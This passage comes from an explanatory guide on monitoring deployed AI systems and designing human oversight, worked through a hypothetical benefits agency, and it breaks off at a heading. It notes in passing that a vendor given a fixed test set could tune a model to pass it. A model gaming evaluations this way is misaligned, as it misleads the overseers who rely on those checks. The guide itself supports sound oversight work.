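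Control limits of this kind are slow to reveal a small, lasting change. If the share settled at 10.3%, most months would still fall inside the limits. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead keeps a running total. Each month the analyst takes the amount by which the share exceeds 9.9%, subtracts 0.1 percentage points to allow for noise, and adds the result to the total, which cannot go below zero. At 10.3% the total grows by about 0.3 points a month, so an alarm set at 1.05 would go off in the fourth month.

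False alarms increase with the number of metrics, just as they do with the number of groups an analyst compares. With 20 independent metrics, each tested monthly at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is again 64%, and the average is one a month. If the metrics tend to move together, false alarms cluster, so fewer months have any, but the average is still one a month.

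With limits at three standard deviations, the 20 metrics would together produce a false alarm about once every year and a half, but the agency would miss more real changes. If the true share of flagged applications rose to 10.4%, limits at two standard deviations would detect the change in a given month about 60% of the time, compared with only 23% for limits at three.

Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the expected proportion of alarms that are false, which suits an organisation with hundreds of metrics and enough staff to look into a few false alarms. A smaller agency could choose four or five metrics that require action and use the rest only to find the cause. It could also wait for a second month outside the limits before acting, but that would be a poor choice for any metric that tracks serious harm.

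### When the right answer arrives late

In the UK's breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram and recall a woman for more tests if they see something suspicious. Nobody knows at the time how many cancers they missed. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) needed 39 months of follow-up to judge Google's AI system on past mammograms, but when they ran it on new ones, they found a problem within about two weeks.

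Researchers ran the AI system at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services in 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold using data from 2016. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had a target recall rate, so they could see that the AI was far above it without waiting for any diagnosis. After they set a stricter threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human readers at both services.

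The AI still ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old and the new data. An overseer who watched only AUROC would have missed a fault that could have led to thousands of healthy women being called back for tests if the programme had used the AI everywhere. Newer equipment may have contributed. In the earlier data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model.

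The recall rate measures how many women the AI would call back, but not whether those women have cancer. A stricter threshold may also miss more cancers, and the live run, with 73 cancers found at screening, was too small to show whether it does. Early figures such as the recall rate are best used to decide when to look more closely, and the organisation still has to collect the outcomes.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* shows a similar split between metrics. Researchers trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted went from 0.04 to 7.42. These figures overstate the change because the first came from the training data, on which a model's predictions tend to add up to the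 right total. Still, a bed manager relying on the AUROC would have thought the model had improved. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large health-care organisation that left the models unchanged. None performed as well as it had before release. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, usually worsened before the systems' ability to rank patients did. Missing inputs and delayed data gave earlier warning than monitoring based on outcomes. The decline was more closely linked to changes in how staff recorded and supplied data than to changes in the patients. Four systems from one organisation are too few to show how common this is, but any organisation can easily count missing and late inputs every day.

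Partial results can mislead. Suppose 40% of the benefits agency's investigations close within a month, and only 20% of those find an irregular application, because complicated frauds take longer to establish. The latest month's precision would appear to be 20%, although it would eventually reach 38%. The analyst should compare flags from different months at the same age, for example 30 days after each was raised.

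An organisation can also pay experts to check some of a system's outputs, so that it learns sooner whether they were correct. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that an AI has reported as normal on its own. The article says that reports of harm are not an adequate substitute, because hospitals report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

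### When the vendor changes the model

Many organisations use AI as a service, and the supplier can change it. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), US agency officials said they buy AI this way, with the vendor providing outputs on an ongoing basis. Commercial systems that read mammograms get regular software updates, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. An update may well improve a system, but a threshold chosen for the old version's scores may be wrong for the new version's.

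To catch an unannounced change, the benefits agency could store 500 past applications and run them through the model every night. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, even one changed flag means somebody has altered the model or the software around it. If its outputs vary, the agency first measures how much. If about 10 of the 500 normally change from one night to the next, an alarm set three standard deviations above that average would go off at 20 changes.

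If the 500 are a random sample and the update changes none of their results, the rule of three puts the share of all applications it would treat differently below 0.6%, or about 120 a month. The agency could add cases that scored close to the cut-off, where a small change in the model would show up first. It should not share the set with the vendor, who could otherwise tune the model to it.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which is partly about AI models that judge other models' outputs, points out that fixed cases cannot show whether a system is still reliable on current ones. The stored applications would contain none of the new forged payslips. The agency therefore needs both the fixed set, where any change in results must come from the system, and fresh random samples, which also reflect changes in the applicants.

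The contract can make changes in a system's behaviour easier to notice by requiring the vendor to announce updates, label each output with a version number and keep the old version available while the agency tests the new one. But agencies are slow to learn from one another's contracts. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four US agencies and found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons learned, such as useful terms on testing and data rights.

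### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues (March 2026), broadly surveys why monitoring is hard. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 with federal staff, companies, academics and civil society groups, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted what participants said into six categories of monitoring, which NIST admits overlap.

| Category | What it covers | Example for the benefits agency |
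|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | False positive rate and recall |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Hours when the model was unavailable |
| Human factors | Whether people find it transparent and its outputs good | Whether caseworkers understand why the model flagged someone |
| Security | Whether it resists attack and misuse | Signs that forgers are testing which payslips get through |
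| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Whether applicants got the notices the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it promotes human flourishing | Rent arrears among families whose payments were on hold |

Participants complained that there were no trusted standards to monitor against, partly because suitable metrics depend on how a system is used. This also makes it hard to build common tools. Participants also considered information sharing immature. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and the customers cannot see inside it. Some participants were unsure whether to report a model's bad behaviour through the same channels as a security flaw. Companies also have little incentive to report incidents, and their logs may contain personal data that they cannot legally share.

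The survey shows which problems people raised, but not how common or damaging each one is. NIST worked from notes rather than recordings of the workshops. It found that human factors took up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the papers, and suggests this could mean that researchers have neglected them.

How often to monitor remained an open question, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others worried that human review could not keep up as systems gained users. Random sampling eases that problem, because 600 cases give almost the same margin of error for 200,000 applications as for 20,000. Frequent updates are harder to handle, because results from an old version may not apply to the new one. If the benefits agency's vendor released a new version every week, and each needed its own sample of 600, the investigations would take 390 hours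 a week, while the ten caseworkers have about 300 in total.

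## What reviewers need, and how well they catch errors

Caseworkers who have enough time may still miss a wrong flag or be unable to do anything about it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if they meet four conditions. Causal power means they can change what the system does or what follows from it. Epistemic access means they know enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Self-control means they can choose that action and carry it out, which is hard for someone who is exhausted or whose task is too dull to hold their attention. Fitting intentions means they want to reduce the risk.

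| Condition | What the benefits agency has to provide | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority to override a flag, with immediate effect on the payment | A caseworker clears a flag, but the payment stays on hold until a manager signs |
| Epistemic access | The applicant's own documents, the reason for the flag, and training on the model's usual mistakes | The caseworker sees only a score |
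| Self-control | Enough time for each file, breaks and some variety in the work | After hours of similar files, the caseworker stops reading the payslips |
| Fitting intentions | Incentives that do not punish disagreement with the model | Clearing a flag takes a written report, while upholding it takes one click |

Sterz and colleagues give a similar example of the last failure. People who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a wrong output stand because they fear they could not justify disagreeing. Having to explain a decision can also make people more careful, so the agency could ask for a short reason whichever way the caseworker decides.

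In this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation that withholds any of these from its reviewers therefore cannot fairly blame them for harm they fail to prevent. Reviewers seem to sense this. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a drone that crashed felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the crash, if they had no meaningful choice.

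The four conditions come from philosophy, law and psychology. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient knowledge" vague because different tasks require different amounts, so the agency cannot use the definition to decide whether five minutes per file is enough. The definition is also partly circular, since one can always say that a reviewer who missed an error did not know enough. An organisation has to measure which errors its reviewers catch to find out whether they meet the conditions.

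Motivation depends partly on how the organisation designs the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred tasks that used their judgement, such as making sure that borderline answers got a fair grade. The workshops did not measure how many grading errors the participants caught.

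### Accepting wrong advice

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a caseworker might pay an applicant who submitted a forged payslip because the model raised no flag. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. The caseworker might uphold a flag even though the applicant's bank statements fully explain what was flagged.

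The bias is more likely when a system usually works well. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is then rational for people to attend to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness. Improving a system can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Assessors who did not know which advice each physician had received gave this group an average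 score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Only half of the recommendations were wrong, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. Automation bias may not explain all of that loss, because the physicians in the comparison group had correct advice on the same three cases, and part of the gap may reflect that help. A third group working without AI would have made it possible to measure the harm of bad advice separately from the benefit of good advice.

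A similar trial published in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1. Again, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light beside each recommendation, whose colour was based on the average rating of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

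The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light works only if the other models detect the error, and they may be better at detecting errors planted by researchers than errors they would make themselves. A green light on a shared error could make a physician more likely to accept it.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on a system for months may also become worse at the task. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction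 with those in the three months after.

Before the tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have changed how they searched. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review of the study, cites earlier research in which people's eyes travelled less far across colonoscopy videos when an AI tool was marking growths. Doctors who have got used to waiting for a marker may search less actively when the tool is off.

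The study has serious weaknesses. It did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the tool's introduction, and the two groups differed in age and sex. The researchers adjusted for this, but Zhou thinks some distortion probably remains. Zhou also notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the detection rate with the tool switched on was 25.3%, lower than before the centres had any AI. Either the doctors' skills had declined so much that the tool only partly made up for it, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients.

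A longer study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023 at one centre that had an AI tool in half of its examination rooms. In the rooms without the tool, doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the tool.

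Two observational studies disagree about loss of skill, so it remains a plausible but unproven risk. An organisation can check for it by regularly having reviewers assess some cases without the system's output. The check is worthwhile even if the system works well, because the organisation will need its reviewers' skills if it ever has to switch the system off.

### When the advice discriminates

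The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of these participants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more when the person they chose had done better.

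The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. One group decided alone, one saw grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and one saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers had told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

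Yet even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The discriminatory advice still changed the overall result. A small bias in the same direction adds up over thousands of decisions, even if no single choice looks unreasonable.

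The experiment may understate what a motivated reviewer can do, because it paid people for picking high performers, not for being fair. But real employers often create a similar incentive. The 13 professionals interviewed after the experiment put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they could not judge their decisions without learning the outcomes. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

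### When reviewers do resist

Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better at catching errors. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop the report. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, which made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study staff decisions up to the end of 2017.

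Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the others. This seems to have been good judgement, because social workers went on to offer services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

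The result is encouraging but modest, since staff still investigated most of the families the tool had wrongly marked. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, whether or not it was wrong about the child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff resisted partly because they heard the original call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They also suggest that it helped that staff had made these decisions for years without a score. The researchers could not say whether new staff, who would lack that experience, would do as well. The benefits agency could give its caseworkers similar access to information by showing them an applicant's documents as well as the model's score.

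A larger body of evidence suggests that people and AI together outperform either alone when people are better than the AI at the task, but do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's AI models existed. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

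In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to always accept its answers. On the birds, people alone scored 81%, and with the AI's help they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

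This is a problem for human oversight because organisations often adopt AI where it outperforms their staff. But most of these experiments measured average performance, which would not show whether a reviewer prevented a few disastrous errors. A reviewer who does so may be worth having even if they slightly lower accuracy.

Neither explanations, a popular remedy, nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference in these experiments. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine opinion piece by researchers, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The traffic lights in the 2026 trial may have done better because they came from other models.

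### Review as signal detection

A reviewer can fail by missing the system's errors or by overriding outputs that were right. Signal detection theory describes both failures with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how strong the evidence of an error must be before the reviewer overrides the output.

Suppose the benefits agency adopts the five-minute check of every flag before a payment goes on hold. Each file gives the caseworker some impression of whether the flag is wrong. Wrong flags give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. If both kinds of impression follow a normal distribution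 with the same spread, then:

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong flags overturned) − *z*(share of right flags overturned)

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the average of a normal distribution. If caseworkers overturn 55% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones, *d′* is *z*(0.55) − *z*(0.10) = 0.13 − (−1.28), or about 1.4. A caseworker with this *d′* who saw one wrong flag and one right flag together would pick out the wrong one about 84% of the time. A caseworker who could not tell wrong flags from right ones would have a *d′* of zero.

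The check would overturn about 679 of the month's 1,235 wrong flags, and the false positive rate would fall from 6.5% to 2.9%, within the agency's limit of 5%. But it would also overturn 75 of the 750 correct flags, so recall would fall from 75% to 67.5%, below the threshold of 70%.

Caseworkers with the same sensitivity can produce quite different results if they use different criteria. In the table, every caseworker has a *d′* of 1.4. The saving is the harm avoided by overturning wrong flags, minus $900 for each irregular application the caseworkers let through.

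| Evidence the caseworker requires | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned | All flags overturned | Monthly saving if a wrong flag does $300 of harm | Monthly saving if it does $600 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 25% | 2% | 16% | $80,000 | $173,000 |
| Moderate | 55% | 10% | 38% | $136,000 | $340,000 |
| Weak | 80% | 29% | 61% | $103,000 | $400,000 |

If a family's wait costs $300, requiring moderate evidence is the best of the three options, but at $600 caseworkers should overturn flags on weaker evidence. The official who sets the value of a family's wait should therefore also tell caseworkers how sure they need to be to overturn a flag. Otherwise each caseworker will choose their own criterion, and whether an applicant gets paid on time will depend partly on which caseworker reviews the file.

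The agency can also use this distinction to decide what to fix. Better documents, more time and training can raise sensitivity. Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical of the model only moves the criterion, so they will overturn more correct flags as well as more incorrect ones.

An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch can be badly misled. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review another AI's recommendations, and together the models caught more than 99% of the planted errors. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and this rose to 96% when each came with a detailed account of how the AI had supposedly checked its work. Human reviewers may react differently to such accounts, but the share of errors they catch also doesn't show how many correct recommendations they reject.

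### How review can widen a disparity

Reviewers may catch more errors in one group than in another. For example, caseworkers might overturn 65% of the wrong flags in Group A and 40% in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applications | 15,200 | 3,800 |
| Wrong flags before review | 760 | 475 |
| Wrong flags after review | 266 | 285 |
| False positive rate before review | 5.0% | 12.5% |
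| False positive rate after review | 1.75% | 7.5% |

Review raises the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates from 2.5 to 4.3, and more than half of the remaining wrong flags are in Group B. A manager who looked only at the total would see caseworkers overturning 55% of wrong flags, as expected.

Review has left applicants in both groups better off and narrowed the gap between them from 7.5 percentage points to 5.75. It would be true for the agency to report that review had reduced the gap, and also for a critic to reply that it had made the treatment of the two groups more unequal. The agency should therefore publish both rates.

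To find the cause, the agency also has to check how often caseworkers overturn correct flags. If they overturn 10% of correct flags in each group, their *d′* is about 1.7 for Group A and 1.0 for Group B. They are then worse at telling correct flags from wrong ones in Group B, perhaps because its members have kinds of work or documents that caseworkers seldom see, and training could help. But if caseworkers overturn only 3% of correct flags in Group B, their *d′* for that group is about 1.6, nearly the same as for Group A. They can then recognise the errors but demand more evidence before they believe an applicant from Group B, so hiding names and other signs of group membership would be a better remedy.

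*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) gave people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased the racial disparity in those decisions. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool neither significantly widened nor reduced racial disparities. An organisation therefore has to measure disparities in decisions after human review as well as in the system's outputs.

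### Measuring the reviewers

The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is the easiest figure for organisations to obtain, but it proves little. A rate of 2% could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. A high rate can be just as misleading. The caseworkers who overturned 55% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones had an override rate of 38%. If they had overturned 38% of flags at random, they would have had the same rate but cleared 285 irregular applications instead of 75. With a wrong flag valued at $300, random overriding would cost the agency about $116,000 a month more than having no check.

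A change in the rate is more informative because it suggests that the system, the cases or the reviewers have changed. To find out which, the agency needs cases whose correct answers it knows.

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' real bags, records whether the screener reacts, and then tells the screener that the threat was not real. The benefits agency could similarly mix test cases into caseworkers' real work, using closed investigations with the identifying details changed. The test cases would need to include both correct and incorrect flags, because if every flag were incorrect, a caseworker could get a perfect score by overturning them all.

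If the agency seeded 100 cases of each kind a month, it could estimate the share of wrong flags that its caseworkers overturn to within about 10 percentage points. The extra work would take about 17 hours a month. But if ten caseworkers split the cases, each would see only ten wrong flags, and the margin of error for each caseworker would be about 31 points. The agency should therefore not reward or discipline anyone based on one month's results. To detect whether caseworkers treat the two groups differently, with a gap as large as 65% versus 40%, it would need about 60 wrong flags from each group.

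Seeded cases can also train reviewers. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training become better at spotting them later, so the agency should tell caseworkers how they did. The cases must look ordinary, or caseworkers will check them more carefully than usual, and the agency must remove them before they trigger a real payment or hold. Seeded cases, like the stored applications the agency runs through the model every night, contain no new kinds of forgery.

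In a blind second review, a second caseworker instead assesses a random sample of current files without seeing the first one's decisions. The agreement rate can make caseworkers look more accurate than they are. If two caseworkers each overturn 55% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on about 62% of files. Two who each overturned 38% of flags at random would agree on 53%. Even high agreement does not prove accuracy, because both caseworkers may share a prejudice or a gap in knowledge. Disagreements are therefore most useful for identifying files that deserve a full investigation, alongside a random sample of the agreements.

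The agency can use the same method to measure automation bias. It gives copies of a mix of flagged and unflagged files to two groups of caseworkers, only one of which can see the flags. If caseworkers who see a flag find the same documents more suspicious than those who don't, the flag is influencing them. Sterz and colleagues describe a related safeguard, in which reviewers see the system's output only after they have formed their own view. This takes longer, but the agency could do it for a sample of files, which would also keep its caseworkers in practice.

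### Do oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Mixed evidence about reviewers raises the question of whether organisations should rely on them at all. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and found that they depend on people overseeing algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests that people often cannot. Green argues that the policies can therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and by letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the consequences.

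If a newspaper reported that the benefits agency's model wrongly flagged 12.5% of legitimate applicants in Group B, the agency could reply that a caseworker checks every flag. That would be true, but 285 families in Group B would still have their payments held each month. The agency might also feel less pressure to fix the model.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then be able to review the case before the agency could go ahead.

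Defenders of human oversight accept much of the criticism. Gaube and colleagues, in the framework from the Dagstuhl seminar, acknowledge that oversight can fail easily and may sometimes be beyond human ability. They propose designing the whole arrangement, including the reviewers' skills, software, time and responsibilities, and judging it by whether it reduces harm. They also treat oversight as only one part of risk management, since it cannot deal with every risk. Laux also looks beyond the individual reviewer, and with Baum recommended an independent overseer where reviewers also make the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the EU's AI law requires the companies that provide high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias. They describe the division of responsibility between these companies and the organisations using the systems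 as asymmetric. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had trained in evaluating AI output. The organisation using a system also controls much of what awareness cannot fix, such as how long reviewers have for each case and whether overriding the system harms their careers.

The two sides differ mainly over who must prove what, and when. Before a government uses a system, Green would require evidence that reviewers can do the job, while a framework for designing oversight could also allow an organisation to start and improve as it goes. The child-welfare study suggests that reviewers can resist a faulty system under good conditions. But results vary so much between settings that an organisation cannot assume its own reviewers will do so, which supports Green on the burden of proof. None of these experiments compared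 a complete oversight arrangement with a system running without one, so the claim that good design makes oversight effective also needs evidence.

Testing reviewers in advance need not take long. Before relying on its five-minute check, the benefits agency could give caseworkers 200 past flags with known answers, balanced between the two groups. After about 17 hours of work, the agency would know whether they catch roughly half of the wrong flags or hardly any. If the test included enough wrong flags from each group, it would probably also reveal a gap between the groups as large as the one in the example.

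## From an alarm to a correction

In the benefits agency's latest monthly figures, the false positive rate is 6.5% overall and 12.5% in Group B, against a limit of 5%. Under the agency's plan, the head of claims must now pay flagged applicants while caseworkers investigate them. Families stop waiting for their money, but the model keeps making the same mistakes, and nobody has made amends to those who waited in earlier months. GAO advises organisations to write corrective actions into the monitoring plan so that staff don't have to devise them after an alarm.

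The agency's plan could look like this, with every deadline counted from the alarm. The programme director is the senior official who is responsible for the whole programme.

| Step | Who may order it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the harm | Head of claims | Same day |
| Confirm the signal | Data analyst | 3 working days |
| Find the cause | Data analyst, with the IT manager | 10 working days |
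| Correct the system | Programme director | 15 working days for a temporary measure, 3 months for a lasting one |
| Repair past decisions | Head of claims | Start within 1 month, finish within 4 |
| Check the correction | An analyst who did not work on it | Monthly for 6 months |

Anyone in the table may halt the automatic holds, but only the programme director may restart them.

### Containing the harm and confirming the signal

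Containment comes first here because wrongly holding a payment can do lasting harm, while the agency can easily reinstate a hold. When stopping a system is dangerous, staff should confirm the signal before they act.

Paying everyone could cost the agency up to $675,000 a month, because the 750 irregular applicants whom the model flags each month would also get their money and the agency might recover none of it. Releasing only Group B's payments would put at most $135,000 at risk, but an applicant's treatment would depend on their group, and the agency's lawyers might well forbid that. The agency therefore pays everyone and looks quickly for a narrower measure.

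Meanwhile the analyst checks whether the alarm is real. With 15,200 legitimate applications in Group A and 3,800 in Group B, chance would typically move the gap between their wrong-flag rates by about 0.6 percentage points, but the gap is 7.5. Faulty records are a more likely explanation than chance. The analyst makes sure that nobody has changed the definition of a wrong flag, and a second caseworker re-reads 40 of Group B's 475 wrongly flagged files with the names removed. If nearly all of those applicants were legitimate, the analyst treats the alarm as real.

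### Finding the cause

The agency runs the same stored applications through the model every night, and the results have not changed, so nobody has altered the model. The analyst then divides the legitimate applications by type of income.

| Legitimate applications | Group A | Wrongly flagged | Group B | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 14,800 | 592 (4%) | 2,950 | 118 (4%) |
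| Income that varies by month | 400 | 168 (42%) | 850 | 357 (42%) |
| All | 15,200 | 760 (5%) | 3,800 | 475 (12.5%) |

Among people with the same type of income, the model treats the two groups alike. The disparity arises because the model counts a jump in monthly pay as a sign of undeclared work, and seasonal jobs are much more common in Group B. That doesn't excuse the disparity, since 525 applicants a month have their payments held because of the kind of work they do. The agency should check that the pattern holds in another month's applications, because the analyst may have tried many ways of dividing the data.

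### Choosing an intervention

| Intervention | When it fits | Effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Change one output | The error affects a single case | Helps one family and leaves the pattern in place |
| Add human review | Reviewers can recognise the error | Caseworkers overturn only 40% of wrong flags in Group B |
| Restrict use | Errors cluster in cases that staff can identify | Prevents 525 of the 1,235 wrong flags |
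| Return to an earlier version | The fault began with an update | None, because the model has not changed |
| Retrain or redesign | The model learned the wrong pattern, and better data exist | Removes the cause, but takes months |
| Suspend | Harm is severe or the cause unknown, and staff can manage without the system | Lets all 1,000 irregular applications through |
| Retire | Corrections keep failing, or something else works better | Premature |

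The programme director decides to restrict the model at once and have it retrained. Until the new version is ready, the agency ignores the model's flags on applications with varying income. This would have lowered last month's false positive rate to 3.9% in Group A and 3.1% in Group B, so the director can let the holds resume for all other applicants.

If 60 of the 750 correct flags were on applicants with varying income, the restriction also lowers recall from 75% to 69%, just below the 70% threshold, and the head of investigations has grounds to object. But the agency set its 5% limit as a constraint and recall as a goal, so the limit takes priority. The director accepts the lower recall for three months and records why. Comparing the harms also supports this decision, since 60 missed cases cost $54,000 a month, while 525 wrong flags do $157,500 of harm even if a family's wait is valued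 at only $300.

Developers make the lasting correction by changing the input. The new version compares the income an applicant declares for a month with that month's payslip instead of the previous month's pay. It first runs alongside the old version for a month without affecting payments.

### Repairing past decisions and checking the result

Suppose the agency finds from its logs that the fault began four months ago. Since then, about 2,100 families with varying incomes have waited for money they were entitled to. The agency has now paid them, but it can also cover their late fees and remove the flags from their files so that no caseworker later treats them as evidence.

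Some victims are harder to find. An applicant who was too ill to send documents may be recorded as irregular, in which case the agency would have counted the flag as correct. The agency should therefore reopen the 240 files of applicants with varying income whom it found irregular in those four months. This would take about 156 hours, and the restriction frees about 380 hours of caseworkers' time a month.

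A metric can improve after a correction that did nothing. Suppose an analyst monitors a small group with 100 legitimate applicants a month and an underlying false positive rate of 5%. In about one month in 35, chance will push the measured rate to 10% or more. The next month's rate will probably be close to 5% again, and whatever the agency did in between will seem to have worked. To test whether a correction works, the agency can introduce the corrected version for a random half of applicants and compare the two halves over the same weeks.

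The retrained model is easier to judge because the original fault was so large. If the model wrongly flags 50 of the month's 1,250 legitimate applicants with varying income, its error rate for them is 4%, give or take about one percentage point, down from 42%. The director could lift the restriction after two such months, provided that errors have not risen for any other group. When Amsterdam corrected Smart Check, errors rose for full-time parents.

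### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

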